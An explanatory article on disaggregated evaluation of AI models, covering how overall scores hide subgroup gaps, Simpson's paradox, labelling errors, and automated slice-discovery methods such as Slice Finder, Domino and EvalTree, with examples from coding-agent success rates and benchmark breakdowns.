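# Disaggregated evaluation and subgroup analysis: finding the factors that change an AI model's performance

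## What an average score hides and how a breakdown is calculated

Disaggregated evaluation measures an AI system's performance separately on different parts of the test data, instead of reporting only one average. The parts may be topics, languages, ranges of input length, kinds of task or groups of users. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the term specifically for groups of people. It compares the practice with clinical trials, whose results the US Food and Drug Administration wants broken down by race, gender and age. The arithmetic is the same for any property used to sort test cases.

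OpenAI, for example, tracks how well coding agents (AI models that write and run code over many steps) do the work that its own researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 18, includes three estimates that the press soon reported together. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a trained model and delivers its output). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the 46% right next to a 75% failure rate on inference code. A reader would naturally conclude that 46% is the average and that the other two figures are the results for a strong and a weak category within it.

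The 46% can't be compared directly with the 79% or the 25%, because they come from separate breakdowns of overlapping work, one by task length and the other by kind of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the 46% covers only October tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, while the 79% and the 25% cover August 1 to October 18, with no length band stated. The 79% can reasonably be compared with the 25%, and the 46% with the 35% that agents reached in October on tasks of four to eight hours.

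### The terms

An item is one test case, consisting of an input, the model's output and a score. A metric is a rule that turns the scores of many items into one number. Accuracy, for example, is the share of items the model gets right. A factor is a property that varies between items and may change performance, such as the task type or the time a person would need. All items that share a value of a factor form a subgroup, which many papers call a slice. The mix is the share of items in each subgroup. A gap is the difference in the metric between two subgroups, or between one subgroup and the whole. OpenAI's agents show a gap of 54 percentage points between monitoring and serving code.

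Small changes to the metric can change these numbers a lot. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Counting assisted successes as well as unaided ones would therefore have more than doubled the result for those tasks.

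Excluding items before scoring can also change the results. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. (The November comparison used an updated method, so this may have changed.) Suppose that agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly fail at 40, and the other 20 outcomes are uncertain. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If uncertain outcomes are common for one kind of task and rare for another, the exclusion alone can create or remove a gap between their reported rates. Barocas and colleagues describe a version of this problem in face recognition. A system has to detect a face before it can identify it, so a test that uses only images with detected faces misses any disparities in detection.

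### The overall score as a weighted average

Suppose a test set has N items in K subgroups, and subgroup k has n_k items, on which the model's accuracy is s_k. The model gets n_k × s_k items right in that subgroup. Adding these up and dividing by N gives the overall score S:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K, where w_k = n_k / N

A subgroup's contribution to the overall average is its score multiplied by its share of the items. The contributions always add up to the overall average if every item falls into exactly one subgroup.

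Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example in which a test set has 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and a system gets every A item right and every B item wrong. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%, the same as for a system that scored 90% on both groups. The overall score is also nearly useless for detecting failures on rare subgroups, because each subgroup counts only in proportion to its share of the test set. A subgroup with a 10% share can never move the score by more than ten points, however badly the model does on it, and one with a 1% share can never move it by more than one point.

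The size of a gap also depends on what the subgroup is compared with. Group B trails group A by 100 points but trails the overall score by only 90, because the overall score includes B. In general, a subgroup's gap from the overall score equals its gap from all other items multiplied by those items' share of the test set. A subgroup that makes up most of the test set is therefore almost guaranteed to score close to the overall score.

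The weights don't have to be shares of items. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads, and this index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The choice of weights can change the score a lot. An agent that completes eight out of ten one-hour tasks and fails a single ten-hour task has a success rate of 73% by count (8 of 11 tasks) but 40% by time (8 of 20 hours). Both figures are correct, but either one is hard to use if the report doesn't give its weights.

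The calculation is different for some common metrics. Word error rate in speech recognition divides errors by words spoken, so each subgroup should be weighted by its share of the words. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so each subgroup should be weighted by its share of those predictions, which depends on the model. Overall root-mean-square error is the square root of the ordinary weighted average of the subgroups' mean squared errors, not a weighted average of their root-mean-square errors.

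### When the total reverses the breakdown

The overall score depends on the mix of items as well as on performance, so a model can score higher than another in every subgroup but lower overall. For example, two hypothetical models, X and Y, might each handle 1,000 items, some with short inputs and some with long ones.

| | Short items | Long items | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 90% (90 of 100) | 60% (540 of 900) | 63% (630 of 1,000) |
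| Model Y | 85% (765 of 900) | 55% (55 of 100) | 82% (820 of 1,000) |

X scores five points higher than Y on both short and long items, yet its overall score is 19 points lower. This is because long items are much harder for both models, and X was tested on nine times as many of them. If Y had been tested on X's mix, its overall score would have been 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 55% = 58%, five points below X. Reweighting scores to a common mix is called standardisation, which a later section covers.

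Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects around 1900. In one medical study, treatment A for kidney stones succeeded more often than treatment B on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). Over all patients, however, B succeeded more often (83% against 78%), because doctors had tended to give A to the patients with large stones, who were harder to treat. A strong AI model could easily score lower overall than a weaker one for the same reason if its users save their hardest problems for it.

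On a fixed test set the reversal cannot occur. If both models face the same items with the same weights, the difference between their overall scores is

S_X − S_Y = w₁(s_X1 − s_Y1) + w₂(s_X2 − s_Y2) + … + w_K(s_XK − s_YK)

When X is ahead in every subgroup, every bracket is positive. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the sum is positive too. For X and Y above, the difference is five points under any shared mix.

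The guarantee applies only when one model leads on every kind of item. If Y scored 65% on long items instead of 55%, X would lead by five points on short items and trail by five on long ones, and the overall winner would be whichever model did better on the more common kind. The factor must also be a property of the input. If an analyst sorts items by the length of the model's answer, or drops those that a model refused to answer, the two models no longer have the same mix of items, even though they started from the same test set, and the reversal becomes possible again.

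Outside fixed test sets, different models routinely receive different mixes of prompts. In live traffic, users choose which model to use for each task. On sites where people write their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers, a model's record depends on who takes part and what they ask. The mix can also change over time, which weakens comparisons between periods, even within a single company.

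In OpenAI's figures, for example, unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise does not isolate a change in capability. The Rundown AI also notes that stronger models or better choices about what to delegate could explain the improvement.

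A change in which tasks people delegate could raise the overall success rate even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose the work in one band consisted only of monitoring, at 79% success, and serving code, at 25%. If monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 40%, the overall rate would rise from about 36% to about 47%. Such a change is plausible, because OpenAI's September report shows notable growth in monitoring between January and August, measured in the tokens (units of text) that agents processed. But the same report describes a drift towards higher-level and longer tasks, which should lower success rates. Splitting the tasks by length removes only part of that second effect, because a band that runs from two hours to four can still fill up with tasks near four. Success doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other, and delegation seems unlikely to explain all of that. The published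 figures don't show how much it does explain.

### Where, by how much and why

A breakdown can answer three questions, each of which needs different evidence. The first is where performance differs. OpenAI's split by task type answers this for monitoring and serving code, at least for the tasks its researchers chose to delegate.

Measuring the size of a performance gap is harder than it sounds. Part of any observed gap may come from chance in which items were sampled, a problem covered in a later section. OpenAI's September charts left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which is a rough safeguard against this. The size of a gap also depends on the scale used. Model X beats model Y by five points on both short and long items, so its advantage in points is constant. But its advantage shrinks with length when measured by relative failure rates, because X fails a third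 less often than Y on short items (10% against 15%) and only a ninth less often on long items (40% against 45%).

The breakdown alone doesn't explain the gap. Serving code may be hard for agents because of the code itself, or these tasks may take longer, and agents do worse on longer tasks of most kinds. Task length would then be a confounder, which is a property linked to both the factor under study and performance that can create a gap or hide one. The 79% and the 25% are not broken down by task length, so nobody can rule out this explanation from the published numbers.

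Barocas and colleagues make the same distinction between evaluations meant to show that a disparity exists and evaluations that look for its causes. One of their examples is a study of five commercial speech-recognition systems, all of which had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. Such systems have an acoustic model, which handles sounds, and a language model, which handles how words follow one another. The researchers had Black and white speakers say the same sequence of words, so they could be fairly sure that the acoustic models caused the disparity. Dividing ordinary recordings into finer subgroups would not have isolated the cause as cleanly.

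Evaluations also differ in how firm a conclusion they aim for. An exploratory analysis searches the data for hypotheses, while a confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the evaluators chose before seeing the data. Barocas and colleagues liken confirmatory analysis to a scientific experiment and say it has to account for every factor that can affect performance, or a spurious correlation may pass for a real disparity. They think this is most feasible for a few especially important groups, in settings where little else affects the result. By their standard, most well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory.

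Those evaluations are not at fault for this, as long as readers treat the results as leads. Someone who notices the 25% for serving code might suspect that agents do worse at serving code than at monitoring even when the tasks are equally long. To confirm that, they would need to define both task types, the length bands and the metric in advance, then use data that played no part in forming the suspicion, such as the following month's tasks. Reanalyzing the August-to-October tasks would not count, because the suspicion came from them.

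Researchers disagree more about the previous step, finding the factors worth testing. Some choose subgroups in advance, from what they know about the system and its users, because a short list made beforehand can't be adjusted to fit the results. Others prefer slice discovery, in which an algorithm searches the data for subgroups where the model does badly, because people rarely think of every way a model can fail. Some use controlled comparison, rerunning the same items with only one factor changed, which they consider the most direct way to learn whether that factor itself matters. Others start by reading individual outputs, because they think nobody can choose sensible factors before seeing what the mistakes look like.

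## The case for subgroups chosen in advance

Evaluators choose the subgroups before they see any results. These might include questions in Swahili, legal questions, or inputs longer than 20 tokens. The evaluators then report the model's score on every subgroup they chose.

The main advantage of choosing subgroups in advance is that other people can check the results. Anyone with the written definition of a subgroup can sort the same items and see whether they get the same score. They can also apply the definition to a competitor's model, or to next year's version, and compare scores. A low score is also easier to interpret, because nobody picked the subgroup for its low score. Someone who searches 1,000 possible subgroups for the worst score will almost always find one that looks bad, even if the model is equally good at everything.

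### Gender Shades and the choices behind a breakdown

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial classifiers that guess from a photograph of a face whether a person is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type and gender as their factors and combined them, so that darker-skinned women, for example, formed their own subgroup. All three classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall.

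The existing collections of face images were little use for this. In Adience, one of two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 86.2% of the subjects had lighter skin, and only 4.4% of the images showed darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset from the parliamentary websites of three African and three European countries, with roughly equal numbers in each combination of skin type and gender. Lighting and pose were fairly constant in these photographs, but the dataset did not control for age, glasses or facial expression.

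Because the subgroups were clearly defined, researchers could return to them later. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the study had pushed the companies to address the disparities.

Barocas and colleagues also use face-based systems to explain the choices that go into any such study, including who does it and where. Outside researchers are often more credible, but they can usually only feed inputs to a finished system and observe the outputs. Its developers can test it before release and examine each component. A laboratory test is cheaper than a test where the system is used, but it can miss the effects of bad lighting at a real office door or of an operator deciding whether to trust the system.

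Evaluators also need data. They can reuse a dataset, scrape a new one from the web, take records from a system already in use, or recruit people and collect data from them. Recruiting is the most flexible option, since evaluators can make every subgroup large enough and ask people which groups they belong to, but it also costs the most. Records from real use reflect the people who encounter the system, but may include very few members of a rare group.

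Evaluators also have to decide how to handle other factors that affect performance. Suppose a face-recognition system has trouble with glasses. Evaluators can keep glasses as common in the test data as they are in real life, which shows what users experience but not why. They can test only people without glasses, which rules out glasses as an explanation but hides any problem that appears only when people wear them. Or they can score people with and without glasses separately within each group. Barocas and colleagues consider this the most conclusive option, although it needs a lot of data.

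### From a factor to a table of scores

The first step is to name a factor and define its values precisely enough that two people would sort the items in the same way. "Long input" is too vague. "Over 20 tokens" is much better, but it still needs the name of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because different tokenizers can give different counts for the same text. For this reason, Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, shortened each test document until it fitted a common limit under eight tokenizers.

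The next step is to label every item. The name of the benchmark an item came from is often a poor label. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in ten languages, with labels for properties such as subject and skill. Of the English items, 65.1% fell outside their benchmark's stated subjects. For instance, ToolBench tests how well models use software tools, but some of its items require knowledge of past basketball teams.

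The evaluator also has to choose a metric that reflects what matters when the system is used. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face scanner at an office entrance. A false negative locks out an employee and a false positive lets in a stranger, so these errors harm different people, and a breakdown of one error rate can miss a disparity in the other. They also note that readers overlook differences between scores in the high nineties. A fall in successful scans from 99% to 98% doubles the number of employees locked out.

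In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in data from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They had two AI models check answers to maths questions and kept the cases where both checkers agreed. When only one of the two answers was correct, voters picked it 74% of the time. A model's win rate in maths is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy in maths.

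Finally, a report should give the item count next to each score, because a single item moves the score by ten points in a subgroup of ten but by only a tenth of a point in a subgroup of 1,000.

### Cut-points and combinations

Continuous factors such as length or age have no natural subgroups, so evaluators have to choose the cutoffs. Barocas and colleagues ask how short a person's hair needs to be to count as "short". The choice of cutoff changes the measured gap between subgroups. Suppose a model gets 90% of items under 20 tokens right, 80% of those between 20 and 40, and 60% of those over 40, with 100 items in each band. If "long" means over 20 tokens, short items score 90% and long ones 70%, a gap of 20 points. If "long" means over 40, the scores are 85% and 60%, a gap of 25 points.

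An evaluator who picks the cut-point after seeing the scores can therefore make the gap look larger or smaller. Fixing the cut-point beforehand prevents this, and reporting several bands instead of two shows more of the pattern. Round-number boundaries also help because other evaluators can reuse them. Splitting the data into equal thirds gives each band enough items, but the boundaries change with every new dataset, so the results are harder to compare.

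Looking at one factor at a time can completely miss a weakness in a combination of factors. Suppose a model gets 90% of short English and long Spanish questions right, but 70% of long English and short Spanish ones. If there are equal numbers of all four types, the model's accuracy is 80% on English, Spanish, short and long questions alike. Neither language nor length shows a gap, but half of the questions are in combinations where the model fails 30% of the time.

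Evaluators can't check every combination, though. Four factors with five values each produce 625 combinations, so a test set of 5,000 items would average eight per combination. Evaluators have to pick a few combinations for a stated reason, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, and collect enough items for those.

### Labelling items with a language model

Many of the subgroups people care about are hard to pick out with a simple program. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing evaluation results. Almost all of the subgroups in those projects relied on existing labels or easy computations such as text length. Searching for keywords doesn't help much. In a set of hotel reviews, the keyword "location" caught only 6% of the reviews that were about location. A longer list of phrases, which the researchers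 wrote after reading 30% of the relevant reviews, caught only 65%.

Their alternative, SemSlicer, uses a language model to label the data. The user supplies a criterion such as "Muslim", and the software turns it into a yes-or-no question. In the more accurate setups, a strong model first answers the question for eight example texts. A smaller, cheaper model then labels the whole dataset using the question and the answered examples.

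Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 subgroups whose members they already knew. They scored the labels with F1, which is high only if most of the items the model selects belong in the subgroup and the model finds most of the subgroup's members. The best fully automatic setup averaged 71.6%, and the best setup with a person editing the instructions averaged 75.9%. They estimated that labeling 6,000 online comments would cost $0.26 to $9.56 per subgroup with the model, compared with $432 with crowdworkers.

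These labels contain many errors, but they were good enough for finding weak subgroups. Seven of the 26 subgroups had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. Using labels from the best automatic setup, the researchers found all seven and wrongly flagged one other. The labelling model was small even by 2024 standards, and current models probably label more accurately, but label errors distort an accuracy gap in the same way whatever their source.

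If the errors are random, they shrink gaps. Suppose a model's true scores are 90% on group A and 70% on group B, the groups are equally large, and a tenth of each ends up with the wrong label. The items labelled A are then 90% real A items and 10% real B items, so their score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. The items labelled B score 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%. The 20-point gap shows up as 16 points. In general, with equal groups and a share e of mislabelled items in each,

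observed gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

Labelling errors distort the gap much more when a subgroup is rare. Suppose B has only 50 of 1,000 items and the error rate is still a tenth. The labeller correctly labels 45 B items but also labels 95 A items as B, so about two thirds of the "B" group are actually A. The observed gap falls from 20 points to about six.

Real label errors are often not random, and nonrandom errors can also widen a gap or create one. In the false alarm, which concerned hateful and harmless comments about gay people, the classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the real subgroup, slightly above its 69.4% on the whole dataset, but 63.8% on the comments that SemSlicer selected. In another dataset, label errors reduced the classifier's shortfall on comments mentioning Black people from 18.5 points to 14.5 and increased its shortfall on comments mentioning white people from 12.1 points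 to 15.4.

Human labels also contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake, and argued that human annotators had wrongly left out 24 of them. Some mentioned "scripture" or "church" without using the word "Christian". In a small case study, a researcher asked for texts about gender and got many that only contained words like "she". The researcher then realised that the criterion was too vague and changed it, because the real interest was in imbalances of power.

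Checking a sample from each subgroup by hand, including some items that the labeller left out of it, gives a rough idea of how far to trust a performance gap. BenchHub's labelling model agreed with its validation labels on 98.6% of items for cultural setting and 96.7% for skill, but only 87.1% for subject. BenchHub reports that its results are robust to label errors of up to 1.5%, far below the 12.9% error rate for subject.

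### What breakdowns by named subgroup have found

Breaking down results can reveal harm even when every overall score improves. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models from 2023 and 2024 to show less gender bias, then looked for side effects on other kinds of bias. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions have an ambiguous context, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half give enough information to identify the right person.

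Accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models when both contexts were combined. The results for questions about physical appearance are very different when split by context. The table shows the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points.

| Model | Both contexts | Ambiguous | Enough information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
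| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

A large gain in one half of the questions outweighs a loss in the other. Paraschou and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, but that would require both halves to move in the opposite direction from the total.

The cause of the loss is less clear. On an ambiguous question, any answer that names a person is scored as an error, whether or not it fits a stereotype, so the models may have become more likely to name someone rather than more prejudiced. That can't be the whole explanation, because all three became more accurate on ambiguous questions about race. The result for Qwen is the least certain, since the fall is small and the same table contains an impossible p-value of 1.611. The falls for Mistral and Llama are too large to dismiss. The researchers didn't need to search for them, because BBQ's creators had already built the two contexts into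 the benchmark.

Breakdowns also reveal differences between models with similar average scores. BenchHub compared 15 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in pairs whose overall English scores were within five points of each other. The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. BenchHub also calculated a "profile gap" for each pair, which is the average size of the difference across categories, ignoring which model is ahead. If one model leads by five points in science and trails by five in culture, the overall difference is zero but the profile gap is five. The median profile gap was 4.70 points by subject, 5.02 by skill and 4.49 by cultural setting.

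Chance alone will produce some profile gap, because the gap is based on absolute differences, which cannot cancel out. With about 33,000 English items, however, chance should account for only a small part of the gaps between broad subjects. In 29.5% of all model pairs, the model that scored higher on science scored lower on art and sports.

Jung and colleagues found similar variation in about 136,000 LMArena votes from April to July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 53 mid-level categories and compared each category's model ranking with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation exceeded 0.93 for home maintenance but was only 0.70 for building the visible parts of websites. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so the overall ranking gives a lot of weight to what developers want.

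They built a tool that lets people choose categories, set their own weights and see how the ranking changes. A company making a tutor for teenagers could drop the programming prompts and give explanations more weight. When the BenchHub team did much the same for a hypothetical English-language legal chatbot, the top model was different from the one on its general-purpose test. Naming the subgroups in advance lets readers decide for themselves how much each one matters.

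### Harder material or a weaker model

A low score in one category does not necessarily mean that the model is bad at it, because the material may simply be harder. The results that Tan and colleagues report for newly published text show this clearly. A model that predicts a text well can be used to compress it into less space, so they measure the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and lower is better. They tested 80 models on 500 documents from each of 14 categories, all from July 2026. These are four of the models:

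| Model | English fiction | Maths papers | C++ code | English encyclopedia | Non-English encyclopedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.17 | 5.98 | 3.16 | 6.98 | 6.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 9.73 | 5.78 | 3.33 | 7.61 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.89 | 6.36 | 3.94 | 7.66 | 7.45 |
| Marin 8B | 9.91 | 6.44 | 4.33 | 7.86 | 10.45 |

All of them score far worse on fiction than on the programming language C++, as do all 25 models in the main results. Lower scores are better, and the best fiction score among those 25 is Gemma's 9.17, while the worst C++ score is 6.20, from a model with only half a billion parameters. Fiction is very likely harder than code for any model to predict, so these scores are poor evidence that the smaller model is better at C++ than Gemma is at fiction.

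Comparing models within a category avoids this problem. Gemma beats Qwen on fiction but loses to it on maths papers. Marin and Llama are almost level on fiction, so Marin's fiction score is not a sign of weakness. But on non-English encyclopedia articles, Marin's result is three points worse than Llama's. Llama does slightly better on those articles than on the English ones, so they are not harder for models in general, and the gap is a weakness of Marin's.

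The method works for accuracy too. If a model drops 20 points from geography to law and comparable models drop just as far, the law questions are probably harder. If the others drop only five points, the model has a problem with law. But a weakness that all the models share will also look like harder questions, and telling the two apart requires an outside standard, such as human scores on the same questions.

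### What developers report, and the subgroup nobody lists

Developers publish few detailed breakdowns by group. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven kinds of social impact, including differences in performance between groups. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 across the seven, and independent evaluations averaged 2.64.

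The comparison favours the independent evaluators, because the team found their work by searching for these topics but counted developers' reports whether or not they mentioned the topics. But the developers' scores are low even without the comparison. Their average for performance differences between groups was below 2 in every quarter, on a scale where 2 means concrete results with limited explanation of the method. It was 0.82 for the 11 models from the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter the team covered. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often happen only if they help the product or "if regulation forces us".

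Choosing the subgroups is also difficult. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, ran interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners struggled to decide which groups were most relevant, which metrics to use and where to get data. Business pressures led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

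The main objection to choosing subgroups in advance is that people list what they already worry about, and a model can fail on something nobody thought to list. Jung and colleagues grouped the LMArena prompts with a clustering algorithm and named the groups afterward. The ranking for data processing and analysis differed most from the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five in this category. An evaluator with a short list of school subjects would have missed this difference.

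Defenders of the approach can accept this and still want a list. Reading outputs or running slice discovery may turn up a suspicious subgroup, but someone then has to define it, label its members and test it on new data before anyone else can rely on the result. Yang and colleagues treat these as separate stages, in which error analysis or an automatic search supplies hypotheses and evaluators test them on labelled subgroups. After both stages, evaluators can add the subgroup to the list for every later model. Some subgroups, such as the languages a product's customers speak, belong on the list whatever a search would find, because buyers need to know the score even when it is good.

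The reply depends on somebody doing the searching. If the list never grows, a model can keep scoring well on it while failing users nobody thought to include.

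## The case for searching for weak subgroups automatically

Some serious weaknesses are hard to think of in advance. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but had learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The models often failed on patients without a drain, which is especially dangerous because those patients may not have been treated yet. Someone who split the results by age or sex could easily miss the problem, since the data may not record which X-rays show a drain.

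*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) argues that developers often don't know a field well enough to name all the important weak subgroups, even after exploring the data for a long time. Tools that let people write their own rules for selecting items don't solve this because, as *iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) points out, users have to suspect a weakness before they can write a rule for it.

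A computer can also search far more combinations of factors than a person can. Chung and colleagues use a US census dataset with 15 features. If each feature had ten values, combinations of three features alone would define 455,000 subgroups. Images and free text often come with no recorded features, so the computer has to form the groups itself.

### The slice discovery problem

A useful weak subgroup must be coherent as well as have a high error rate, meaning that its members share something a person can recognise. Without that requirement, anyone could collect all the items the model got wrong and report a group with 0% accuracy, and nobody would learn anything from it.

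Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the problem formally. They start with a fixed model, a set of items with correct answers, and a loss, which is a number that gets higher as the model's answer gets worse. A slice discovery method takes these and produces a rule that places each item inside or outside a slice S. The slice must satisfy

average loss in S > average loss over all items + ε

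where ε is a margin chosen by the user. Subject to that condition, the slice should be as coherent as possible.

Eyuboglu and colleagues use a slightly different definition. They compare the slice with the items outside it, which gives a larger gap for the same slice. For models they trained themselves, they set the margin at ten percentage points of accuracy.

Coherence is harder to define. Eyuboglu and colleagues check whether a discovered slice matches a group that people had already labelled, which works only where labels exist. Yu and colleagues instead link every item to its most similar neighbours, then divide the number of links that stay inside the slice by the number of items in it. The result is high for a slice of very similar photographs and close to zero for a random handful.

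### Searching combinations of recorded features

Slice Finder, the system that Chung and colleagues built, works on data with recorded features. It first divides numerical features such as age into ranges. It then searches as follows:

1. Take every subgroup defined by one feature value, such as "education = doctorate", and compare the model's average loss on it with the average loss on all other items.
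2. Set aside the subgroups where the difference is too small to matter. Test the others for statistical significance, starting with the largest.
3. Report the subgroups that pass both checks, and don't divide them any further.
4. Add one more feature value to each subgroup that failed either check, and repeat until the search has found as many weak subgroups as the user wanted.

The first check uses an effect size, which measures the difference relative to how much the losses vary from item to item:

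effect size = √2 × (L_S − L_R) / √(σ²_S + σ²_R)

L_S and L_R are the average losses in the subgroup and in the rest of the data, and σ²_S and σ²_R are the variances of those losses. An effect size of 1 means the average losses differ by about one standard deviation. The second check is Welch's t-test, which tests whether chance could explain the difference and allows for groups of unequal size. Slice Finder uses both checks because a very large subgroup can have a significant but trivial gap, and a tiny one can have a large gap by chance. It also adjusts for the number of tests, which a later section covers.

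Chung and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The average loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations. But the effect size was larger for men (0.28) than for professionals (0.18), because men are compared with women, for whom the model had a loss of only 0.22.

To test the search, the researchers planted weaknesses by flipping the correct answers for half the items in random subgroups. Slice Finder recovered these subgroups more accurately than a decision tree, which cuts the data into groups that can't overlap. Both did much better than grouping similar items. On the real data, the groups of similar items had an average effect size of around zero, so grouping by similarity alone is a poor way to find where a model fails.

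The rule against dividing reported subgroups keeps the list of results short, but the reported subgroups can be too broad. For example, if the search reports people with doctorates as a weak subgroup, it never checks whether the errors are concentrated among the younger people in that group.

Yuan and colleagues extend this kind of search to text by treating each word or short phrase as a feature. Their system narrows the vocabulary to a few hundred promising words, then looks for words and combinations of words associated with high error rates. A subgroup has to cover at least 5% of the data. The system finds weaknesses tied to particular words, but would struggle to find one tied to something that appears in many different wordings, such as sarcasm.

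### Grouping items by similarity

Other methods handle images and text with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes for an item. Similar items get similar lists, so treating the numbers as coordinates puts two photographs of snowy streets close together. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby points. K-means, a common one, places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change.

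Ordinary clustering ignores whether the model was right. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, takes this into account in three steps.

The first step is to embed the items with a network such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images and maps images and text into the same space. A photograph of a dog therefore lies near the word "dog".

The second step clusters the items by their embeddings, correct labels and model predictions together. Domino treats the data as a set of overlapping clusters, each with a typical embedding, label and prediction, and adjusts the clusters to fit the data as well as possible. One cluster might contain pictures of empty sky that the model labels "bird". A setting controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embeddings. Raising it gives clusters with more uniform errors, and lowering it gives clusters whose members look more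 alike.

The third step finds a phrase to describe the group. Domino averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For a group of cars in snow, subtracting the average embedding for cars should leave something close to the embedding of "snow".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had at least one known weak slice. Domino found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's correct name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the kind of weakness. But for weaknesses caused by a misleading correlation, as in the chest-drain example, simply sorting photographs by correct label and prediction worked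 better than Domino's clustering.

Later methods do better on the same test. Yu and colleagues choose up to a fixed number of items for each slice by directly maximising the items' total loss plus a bonus for links between them. On average, 47% to 61% of the ten items their method ranked highest belonged to the known weak slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. *CB-SLICE* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that first predict concepts a person can name and then use those concepts to reach an answer. It favours slices whose items share the same true concepts and the same mistaken ones.

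These success rates are still low, so a search that finds nothing is little evidence that a model has no serious weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security.

### EvalTree: grouping questions by the skill they need

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups benchmark questions by skill instead of by wording, because two maths questions can both be about trains but need different skills. A language model reads each question and its solution and writes a short description of the skill required, leaving out the question's details. EvalTree embeds these descriptions and clusters them with K-means, trying between two and ten clusters and keeping the number that separates them best. It splits each cluster the same way until it reaches single questions, which produces a tree with broad skills near the top and narrow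 ones near the bottom. A language model then names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

EvalTree doesn't use the scores of the model under evaluation until this point. It marks a branch as weak if the model's accuracy on it is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. It reports a weak branch only if every sub-branch with at least 20 questions is also weak, and otherwise searches further down the tree. If a model is weak at algebra only because it fails at abstract algebra, EvalTree should report abstract algebra. The significance level applies to each branch separately, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches tested. They suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold.

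On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometry with trigonometry. Even an average over all geometry questions could hide this weakness.

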